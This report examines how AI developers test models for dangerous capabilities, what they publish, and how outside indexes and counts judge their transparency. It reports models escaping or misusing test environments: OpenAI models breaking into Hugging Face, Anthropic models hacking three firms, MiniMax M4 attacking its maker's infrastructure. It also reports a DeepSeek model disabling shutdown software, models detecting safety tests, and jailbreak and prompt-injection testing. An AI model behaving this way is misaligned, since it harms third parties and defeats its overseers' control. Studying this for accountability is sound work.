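# Independent studies of how technology companies test AI for safety and what they publish

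## How AI companies test their models, and who checks them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence test their own models for danger before releasing them. Staff try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and how easily someone could get it to ignore its restrictions. The companies also choose which results to publish and write the policies on what happens after a bad result. Since 2023, university groups, non-profits, research firms and government auditors have studied how much of this outsiders can see and check.

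A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and a developer is a company that trains and releases models. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba are developers that also have large technology businesses besides AI. The studies also cover companies that specialize in AI, especially OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some studies also cover xAI, the French company Mistral or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

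### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra is a convenient model to follow because two days earlier OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the preceding weeks.

Developers start testing a model before its training ends, using copies saved along the way, known as snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it generally tests several snapshots, then bases its judgment of risk on both the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it.

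Each of these tests is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluations that determined how Astra was handled were dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with harms such as biological or cyber attacks. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty source code, a short description and the eventual fix, and has to build a working attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets five attempts per flaw and partial credit for 16 signs of progress. It earns full marks for a flaw if any attempt ends with it running code of its own choosing, and Astra scored 100% overall.

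OpenAI questioned the perfect score because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known one, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also tested Astra against a specially hardened browser and operating system, and Irregular, an outside firm, ran tests too. Based on all this evidence, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels on its scale. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

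Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model that declines to answer half the questions on a virology test, for example, will score poorly even if it knows the answers. Astra scored 48.44% on 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, and 63.46% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the usual refusals, for the most sensitive tests. Anthropic used an early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for several of its biological and chemical weapons tests, and found that even this version occasionally refused.

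The Critical rating obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, the measures meant to stop a capable model from causing harm. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, screened conversations with automatic classifiers, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that can halt the model's own unauthorised actions. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did this work. Part of the delay, however, stemmed from an earlier cybersecurity evaluation in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten the security of its infrastructure.

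Anthropic takes another approach to safeguards, offering one model under two names. In the latest pair, from November 2026, Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When the first Fable came out in June, one of its safeguards automatically sent certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

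Once the safeguards are in place, the developer tests whether they hold. In a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to drop its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results are hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were on, and a result from one setup can't be used to work out the result from another. For the jailbreak results in its system card, OpenAI turned off the outer layers, such as classifiers, to measure the resistance of the model itself. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested a version with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran its capability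 tests with the classifiers off because it wanted to see everything the model could do.

Most evaluations of AI models are first-party, meaning the developer runs them itself. Gray Swan and SecureBio carried out third-party evaluations, which are run by someone outside the developer. Both companies are expanding this work, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). Anthropic ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, though outside testers' findings fed into its decision to launch. Outsiders test unreleased models because developers choose to let them in, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* points out.

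The company itself decides whether to release a model. Under rules OpenAI adopted in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, and management then decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI chose a staged release for Astra. It made the model public but planned to limit its advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers at first and widen access for defenders later.

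Developers publish most of their safety test results in a model report, a document about one model that comes out with its release. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs a system card; other developers use the term model card. These reports can be very long, with Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1 running to more than 200 pages. But length is a poor guide to reproducibility, meaning whether an outsider has enough detail to run the same test and compare results. ExploitBench is public, but the newer set of 20 flaws is internal to OpenAI. Even results on the public test are difficult to reproduce, because the cyber results that OpenAI charted before the release came from a level of access that ordinary customers do not have.

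Companies sometimes revise a model report after publishing it. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had added warnings about the limits of its tests of the model's behaviour and corrected several scores on a health test after finding a mistake in the set-up. It listed both edits in a change log. Researchers who downloaded the report on the first day therefore had different scores from those who downloaded it in October.

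### What a safety framework promises

"Critical" is a term from OpenAI's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's policy, written in advance, on which test results would count as dangerous and what the developer would do about them. It applies to one model after another, whereas a model report gives the results for a single model. An outsider can compare the two and ask whether the company did what it said it would.

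In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the central promise is not to deploy very capable models until the company has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. One at the Critical level needs them during development too, since it could do damage before any customer touches it. In cybersecurity a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

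- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Both conditions require judgment rather than a test score, because neither "many" nor "sufficiently" is defined by a number. OpenAI's own staff had to decide that a perfect ExploitBench result, the newer flaws and the expert exercises together amounted to Critical, and then that the new safeguards were enough.

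Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. The version in force from July 2026 is the ninth since September 2023. Its central table lists dangerous levels of capability, what Anthropic plans to do when a model reaches each one, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry ought to do. The industry-wide measures are the most demanding in the table, but they are recommendations, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

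The Mythos 5.1 report shows how thresholds work in practice. The lower threshold covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and the company applies the matching safeguards, as it had for earlier models. The higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. For this threshold, Anthropic relied more on human judgment. Biology experts who worked with the model rated its helpfulness at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and reviewers said it lacked original ideas and made errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the higher threshold, though someone else could be less sure after looking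 at the same ratings.

Anthropic also publishes a third type of document, the risk report, in which it weighs the abilities of all its models at a given date against the safeguards around them. The company released the latest, *Risk Report* (2026), in August with some passages blacked out.

### Kinds of independent study

Outside researchers have checked these tests and documents in several ways, and each gives them a different view of the company.

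The best-known studies are indexes, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index. They score companies on a list of indicators, which are yes-or-no or graded questions such as whether the developer names its outside testers. The scorers see what a company has published and sometimes its written answers to their questions. They do not see the tests being run, so a company can get full marks for describing a poor test thoroughly.

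Document reviews are narrower and more detailed. Reviewers read safety frameworks or model reports line by line, often comparing an old version with a new one. In a framework, they look for material changes, which are edits that alter what a commitment requires, who must meet it, when, or with what consequence. They can then calculate a silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. Reviewers cannot tell from the documents alone whether anyone at the company follows them.

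A release count is a simpler method that lists the models a company released over some period and records which of them came with published safety tests, and how soon after release. The count reveals models with no published tests, which a reviewer of documents can easily miss. It cannot show whether the company skipped a test or ran it and withheld the result. It also omits models that a developer uses only internally.

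Other researchers test the product itself rather than study the developer's documents. They use it as a customer would and record how it responds to dangerous or sensitive requests. This lets them observe its real behaviour with the safeguards running, whatever the developer has published. They usually cannot see how the model behaves without its safeguards, or which layer of protection stopped a request. For example, someone who asked the first Fable biology questions may have been grading answers from Opus 4.8. Developers also change their products often, so results can quickly go out of date.

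Of the outside checks, an audit involves the most access to a company. The auditor checks the company's claims against stated criteria, using evidence the public may not see, such as internal records, unreleased models and interviews with staff. Only an auditor has much chance of learning about a test that the company never published. But auditors see only what the company agrees to show them, and everyone else has to rely on the auditor's account of it, so an audit's value depends a good deal on the terms of access.

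Readers of these studies need to distinguish whether a developer tested its model, whether it published the test, and whether the safeguards worked. Counting the releases that came with published tests helps answer the second question, but people can easily mistake the count for an answer to the first. Testing the product helps answer the third, but doesn't show how much the company published. A company may have published nothing about a chatbot that refuses every dangerous request, or a 200-page report on one that complies after ten minutes.

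## Unpublished tests, concealed tests and justified secrecy

When a developer releases a model without publishing any safety results, outsiders cannot tell why. The developer may have skipped the tests, or run them and not published the results. It may also have had a good reason to keep the results private, such as that they included working instructions for an attack. These possibilities call for very different responses, so it helps to ask what evidence would show each one.

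### Five explanations for a missing result

The developer may have run no test at all. This is very hard for an outsider to establish, since a search would also find nothing if the test were secret. Convincing evidence, such as an admission, staff testimony, or a complete set of test records with no entry for the model, would have to come from inside the company. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, offers some circumstantial evidence about Chinese developers. The leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and several people argued that American limits on computing power leave them with fewer resources for testing. That makes skipped tests plausible, but people who want the limits lifted have an interest in making this argument, and it doesn't identify any model that went untested.

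A developer may also run a test and not publish it. Outsiders then learn of the test only if someone reveals it, such as a former employee, an auditor or the company itself in a later document. DeepSeek may be an example. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that the company had evaluated its models for serious risks and kept the results private. The scope and timing of the evaluation remain unknown, and attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate that the chance DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art dangerous capability tests is less than one in five. Both claims could be true, because DeepSeek's evaluation may have been well short of the state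 of the art.

Late or partial publication is much easier to demonstrate, because anyone can compare dates and look for gaps. Delay matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them if a later test goes badly. Outside testers publish partial results too. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out, so readers often cannot connect a bad result to a product they use.

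A developer can also withhold a result and say why. The evidence that something was withheld is then the developer's own statement, ideally with visible gaps in the text, like the blacked-out passages in Anthropic's August risk report. Outsiders still have to judge whether the stated reason covers everything the developer left out.

Lastly, the developer may publish a result and misdescribe it. It might report a low score on a virology test without mentioning that the model refused half the questions, or present results from an early version as those of the finished model. An outsider needs the underlying records or a rerun under the same conditions to show this. A different result on a rerun proves little by itself, because the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards since the first test.

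Outside tests can fill a gap in public knowledge without revealing why the gap existed. In October 2026, a Chinese AI safety group published tests of DeepSeek's latest model. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. DeepSeek may or may not have already known this. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote, "The developer did not self-report results for agent security benchmarks." It did not claim that Z.ai had never run such tests. CAISI then ran its own, planting malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether the model would follow them.

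### When a company is concealing something

ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Reuters story, has a headline accusing Chinese AI giants of hiding the truth about safety tests. The text below the headline reports only that researchers looked for published results and rarely found any.

To conceal a result, a company has to know about it and choose to keep it from people who would otherwise expect to learn of it. Concealment therefore requires intent, but not malice. A company that withholds a bad result is concealing it whether it does so to avoid a public panic or to protect its share price.

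An incident at Anthropic shows why the definition of concealment has to include knowledge. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. It discovered that a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access months before, and that Anthropic's models had then hacked three other firms, stealing data from one and planting malware at another. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, stress that nobody detected the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic could not have been concealing the break-ins from the public during those months, because it had not noticed them itself. Its failure was one of monitoring, which is arguably worse than concealment.

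On this definition, a developer that ran no test has no result to conceal, though it can conceal the lack of testing by letting customers believe that it tested. A developer that ran a test and never published it might be concealing the result, or might never have considered publishing. An internal message ordering staff to keep a bad result quiet would prove concealment, as would a false denial. Publishing every test a model passed and none that it failed would be strong grounds for suspicion, although an auditor would still need to check whether the failed tests had been faulty. When a company publishes only part of its results, what it leaves out matters more than how much it leaves out.

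A developer that openly withholds a result and gives its real reason is keeping the result secret without concealing that it exists. Readers know that something is missing and can trust the report less for that reason. If the stated reason is a pretext, the developer is concealing its motive and perhaps how much is missing. Misdescription is often just a mistake. The wrong health scores in OpenAI's first Astra report misinformed readers, but OpenAI wasn't concealing anything. If OpenAI had found the error and left the scores up, it would have been concealing the error.

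Outsiders almost never see internal messages, so under this standard a developer could hide bad results for years without anyone being entitled to say so. A developer could even avoid running a test so as to have nothing to disclose. This is a good reason to criticise silence directly, but not to lower the standard for an accusation. The LessWrong estimate of DeepSeek's testing comes with an objection to the company's lack of transparency, which holds even if DeepSeek's private tests are excellent. When a company has promised to publish and hasn't, outsiders can establish from the public record that it broke the promise, without knowing anyone's motive.

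### What the SemiAnalysis count proves

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, searched for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures from the Reuters story. SemiAnalysis found a safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. These figures leave 13 releases unaccounted for, which presumably had some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a particular model.

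According to ПРАЙМ, SemiAnalysis accepted any specific result for a named model, including results from tests of dangerous capabilities, harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. A single toxicity score would apparently have been enough. But a developer that published one set of results for a whole family of models could have fared badly, because each result had to be for a named model.

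The percentage also depends on what counts as a release. The total averages about 95 models per company in less than six years, so it very likely includes many small, specialised or lightly updated versions, for which few people would expect a full safety report. If only one release in ten was important enough to need one, and all 31 published results belonged to this group, the rate would be about 36% rather than 3.6%, and the rate at launch about 10%. Even on these generous assumptions, most of the important releases would have come without results. But the original figure is a share of all releases, so it does not show what share of major Chinese models had published tests.

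A single figure for the whole period also doesn't show whether practice has improved. SemiAnalysis started its count in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before any developers routinely published tests for dangerous capabilities. Yearly rates would be more useful for judging current behaviour.

The count is strong evidence that, for the great majority of these releases, a business choosing a model could not look up a safety result from the company that made it, and at launch almost never could, whether or not the company had tested the model privately. Because companies could have run such private tests, as China Economic Review notes, the count is almost no evidence of how many models they tested. The true share could be anywhere from 3.6% to 100%. The searchers may also have missed results for some of the 813, so "no disclosure found" is more accurate than "no disclosure".

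SemiAnalysis also reached a narrower conclusion about frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, which avoids the problem of minor releases. It found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish such tests. SemiAnalysis noted that Beijing's binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to run or publish tests of this kind. The companies were therefore not breaking those rules by publishing no such tests. Neither ПРАЙМ nor China Economic Review carried a reply from any of the nine.

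Some of the nine have begun to disclose more since SemiAnalysis finished its count. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that around the start of December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for managing serious risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax gave more detail, saying that its new M4 model had broken cryptographic schemes with no publicly known weaknesses, found numerous serious flaws in widely used software, and escaped from its test environment to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a small group of Chinese research institutions. Ma was writing for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting the companies as responsible. Even so,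 MiniMax disclosed a dangerous capability when it publicly admitted that M4 had attacked its systems.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

American developers have also left gaps, and for three models released in 2025 the public record is detailed enough to trace what happened. Google and OpenAI had voluntarily committed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on significant new models more powerful than the existing frontier. xAI did not join that agreement, but it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, as did Google and OpenAI. The 16 original signatories, and four companies that joined later, promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies with published frameworks, including Google DeepMind,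 OpenAI and xAI but none of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, a product head for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card once the model was generally available. A short card followed on 16 April, with little on dangerous capabilities, and Google had supplied fuller results by the time it declared the model generally available in June. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Google's defence that the release was experimental is not very persuasive, because the public was already using the model and exposed to whatever risks it carried.

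OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said there would be no system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need one. Whether this broke the 2023 promise depends on what "frontier" meant. GPT-4.1 was more capable than anything on sale in July 2023, but by the spring of 2025 OpenAI had stronger models. In May the company opened a web page of safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1. Customers got some results a month late, with far less explanation than a system card would have given.

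The most serious gap was xAI's. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, but published no safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. Nobody outside xAI could tell whether it had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, then said that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations, and on 20 August xAI published a model card with results. The company had tested the model but published the results six weeks after launch. Any of SemiAnalysis's 813 releases could be reclassified in the same way if its developer disclosed unpublished tests.

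All three companies later published more promptly. OpenAI released a full system card for Astra. In November 2025, Google published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework with Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI published a card for Grok 4.1 on launch day. The public record does not show that any of them concealed a result in 2025. Google and OpenAI announced what they were leaving out and gave reasons, though weak ones, while xAI never publicly explained its delay.

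### Which reasons for secrecy hold up

Some details of safety tests should stay secret, but a developer with a good reason to withhold one paragraph may be tempted to withhold the whole report. A reason for keeping something from the public also may not justify keeping it from a regulator or an auditor.

The best reason for secrecy is that the details are dangerous. If a model writes a working attack on unpatched software or fills in a missing step in making a pathogen, publishing its answer could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. That danger justifies withholding the answers, some of the questions, and any jailbreak that still works. In cybersecurity, the need for secrecy often ends once the software's makers have fixed the flaw, but a biological protocol may stay dangerous for decades. The danger seldom justifies hiding that a test took place, who ran it or the overall score.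 Attackers can learn from a high score which model is worth misusing, but OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating and its perfect score on ExploitBench without publishing the new attacks.

A developer can still show dangerous details to a regulator with the right expertise and security. A government department responsible for biological weapons may be better able than the developer to judge how dangerous an answer is. But each additional reader increases the chance of a leak, so it is reasonable to limit access to a few people and, for the most dangerous material, to have them read it on the developer's premises.

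Developers also have reason to keep test questions private. Published questions can end up in training data, and a rival might deliberately train on them to improve its score. OpenAI had this worry about ExploitBench when it built its second set of 20 flaws. But a private test can still fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of this kind to nearly the level of American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score in the same research, almost 80%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Keeping the questions private does little about this, because a model can recognise an artificial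 scenario it has never seen before.

This reason therefore justifies keeping secret the questions, the answer key and perhaps the exact grading instructions. The developer can still publish the score, the number and type of questions, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. It can also release old questions after replacing them. Regulators and auditors don't train competing models, so showing them the questions gives nobody an advantage unless the questions leak. Government testers already keep some tests secret. CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. CAISI had built some of these privately with universities and other federal agencies, so several institutions can evidently share a test without publishing it.

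Trade secrets are a more awkward reason for secrecy because they can include details that outsiders need. A developer can fairly protect its training data, its model's design and the internal software it uses to get the best performance in a test. Because that software is part of the elicitation, an outsider without it may be unable to reproduce the result. A developer can reduce this problem by describing what the software does without releasing the code. It can also publish the result itself without giving away a trade secret, since a rival can't copy a model by learning that it scored 60% on a virology test.

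Companies in other industries regularly show commercial secrets to outsiders who check their work. Freedman and Hadfield compare AI developers with public companies, which cannot declare their own accounts sound, and drug companies, which do not have the final say on their clinical trials. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may keep sensitive commercial information from the public when disclosure would do disproportionate harm, but should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government. Secrets are harder to protect when a private auditor also works for the developer's competitors. A confidentiality agreement may not be enough, and the developer could reasonably insist that different staff work on each account.

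Legal exposure is the weakest reason for keeping test results from the public. A published result can become evidence in a lawsuit, especially if it shows that the company knew about a danger before releasing the model. But worse results create greater exposure, so a company that accepted this reason without limits would withhold the findings its customers most need. A company may sensibly let lawyers check the wording or hold back details of a case already in court, but a policy of publishing only results that could never be used against it in court would be much harder to defend.

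Unlike the other reasons, legal exposure also gives a company a motive to keep results from a regulator, which may be the body that imposes the penalty. If officials can punish every bad result they see, a developer might test less or write less down. Lawmakers could limit how officials use results that a company hands over voluntarily, while still punishing companies that release a dangerous model or lie about it. In China, by contrast, Chang and Hsiao attribute companies' secrecy about AI risks to Beijing's own caution. If they are right, the authorities may already have seen results that the public has not.

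## What company scorecards measure

Researchers who build an index assess every company with the same questions. They can record that a result is missing without determining why, and they produce a number or grade that a customer or legislator can use at a glance. The two main indexes are the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 and gave OpenAI 35, and the AI Safety Index, which uses letter grades and gave OpenAI a C. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing the questions.

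### From documents to a score

Researchers make an index by choosing the indicators and the companies, collecting the documents, and judging them against each indicator. Different choices at any of these steps would produce different scores.

One indicator in the Transparency Index, for example, is whether the developer evaluated its model's risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. A scorer looks for a model report, checks its date, and gives one point or none. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point in 2025. Google was scored on Gemini 2.5, whose model card came out three weeks after the model's public release. That delay alone would probably have kept Google from getting the point, however good its tests were.

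The AI Safety Index relies on expert judgment. A grader reads evidence on several related indicators, then gives the company a single letter grade for the whole group. The Transparency Index uses yes-or-no questions, so readers can trace every lost point to a specific question, which they can't do with a letter grade. But an expert grader can mark a company down for a weak test, whereas someone scoring yes or no has to give a weak test the same point as a good one.

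### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored the companies that make foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains how they produced the third edition of their scorecard, which came out in December 2025.

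The scorecard has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour, computing power, energy and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 indicators for their flagship model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team wrote the reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The team did not score the other ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which had declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its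 team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies all sell to businesses.

For the six companies without reports of their own, the team searched websites, model cards and research papers, and had an AI agent run the same search separately. On average, the agent missed information that people had found on eight indicators per company, but it found extra information on 13, and on at least eight for every company. People still had to check its results because some were irrelevant. Specialists who spent weeks searching still missed a good deal of public information, so other studies that depend on searching, including SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases, may also have missed some.

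Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to begin contesting them, which many did at length in emails and meetings. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 indicators each, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19.

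The average final score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The middle seven were Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). Mistral scored 18, and Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The paper gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 are consistent with its average.

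Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing the data, and many regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. Anthropic answered 27 of the indicators with the same sentence, saying that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, such as that figures on computing power could help rivals and attackers work out how it builds its models.

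Wan and colleagues argue that companies that stay silent are largely choosing to, because IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. This is a fair reply to the claim that disclosure is impossible. It is less convincing on how much disclosure would hurt a company, because IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, and a company spending far more to stay at the frontier has more to lose by revealing its methods.

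### The fall from 58 to 41

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre behind the Index, lists as a key finding that the average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024. The researchers changed the questions, the companies and the way they gathered answers over the same period, so the fall is not a reliable measure of how much more secretive the industry became.

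Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged older ones to make the other 36. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for the uninformative statement that its language model was capable of "text generation". Now it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. The researchers also began to count a test as reproducible only if its code and prompts were public.

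The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% (14 of 19) in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025. This matters because companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

Only nine companies appear in both years. Based on the published scores and year-on-year changes, their average fell by five or six points, about a third of the reported 17-point fall. Most of the reported fall therefore came from a change in which companies the team scored. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. Even the nine companies' scores are not directly comparable between years, because the questions changed and two of the companies, Anthropic and Mistral, had stopped writing their own reports.

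The average for the nine also doesn't show how much their individual changes differed. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Comparing one company's answers to the same question over time gives better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 describing the behaviour it wanted to restrict, but published none for Llama 4. These companies became less open about those specific things, but the Index can't establish how much less open the industry became as a whole.

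### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology, especially AI. It publishes the *AI Safety Index* twice a year. The fourth edition (July 2026) covers nine companies that build, or recently built, some of the most capable models, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It does not cover IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, so the two indexes have no top scorer in common.

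The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which they sorted into six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

The institute collected public documents, news reports and outside benchmark results. It also sent each company a 35-question survey on topics that companies rarely publish information about, such as whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts in AI research and policy then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert could decide how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on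 the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
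| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

Only the gaps between the leading three companies, Meta, and the rest are wide enough to take seriously. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the institute gives it a C+ in one passage of its own text. OpenAI would probably have earned a C+ if a single expert had raised one of its six domain grades by a full letter. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

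The panel's comments are often more informative than the letter grades. In risk assessment, reviewers praised OpenAI for the breadth of its tests and Anthropic for its tests of deception and of models doing AI research on their own. They found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing and noted that hardly any company obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. They also noted that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Elsewhere, they criticised the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause development.

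The evidence is already becoming out of date. The graders considered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not Astra or any version of Fable, and the Transparency Index assessed models that were flagships in May 2025. At the start of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects, but no winter edition.

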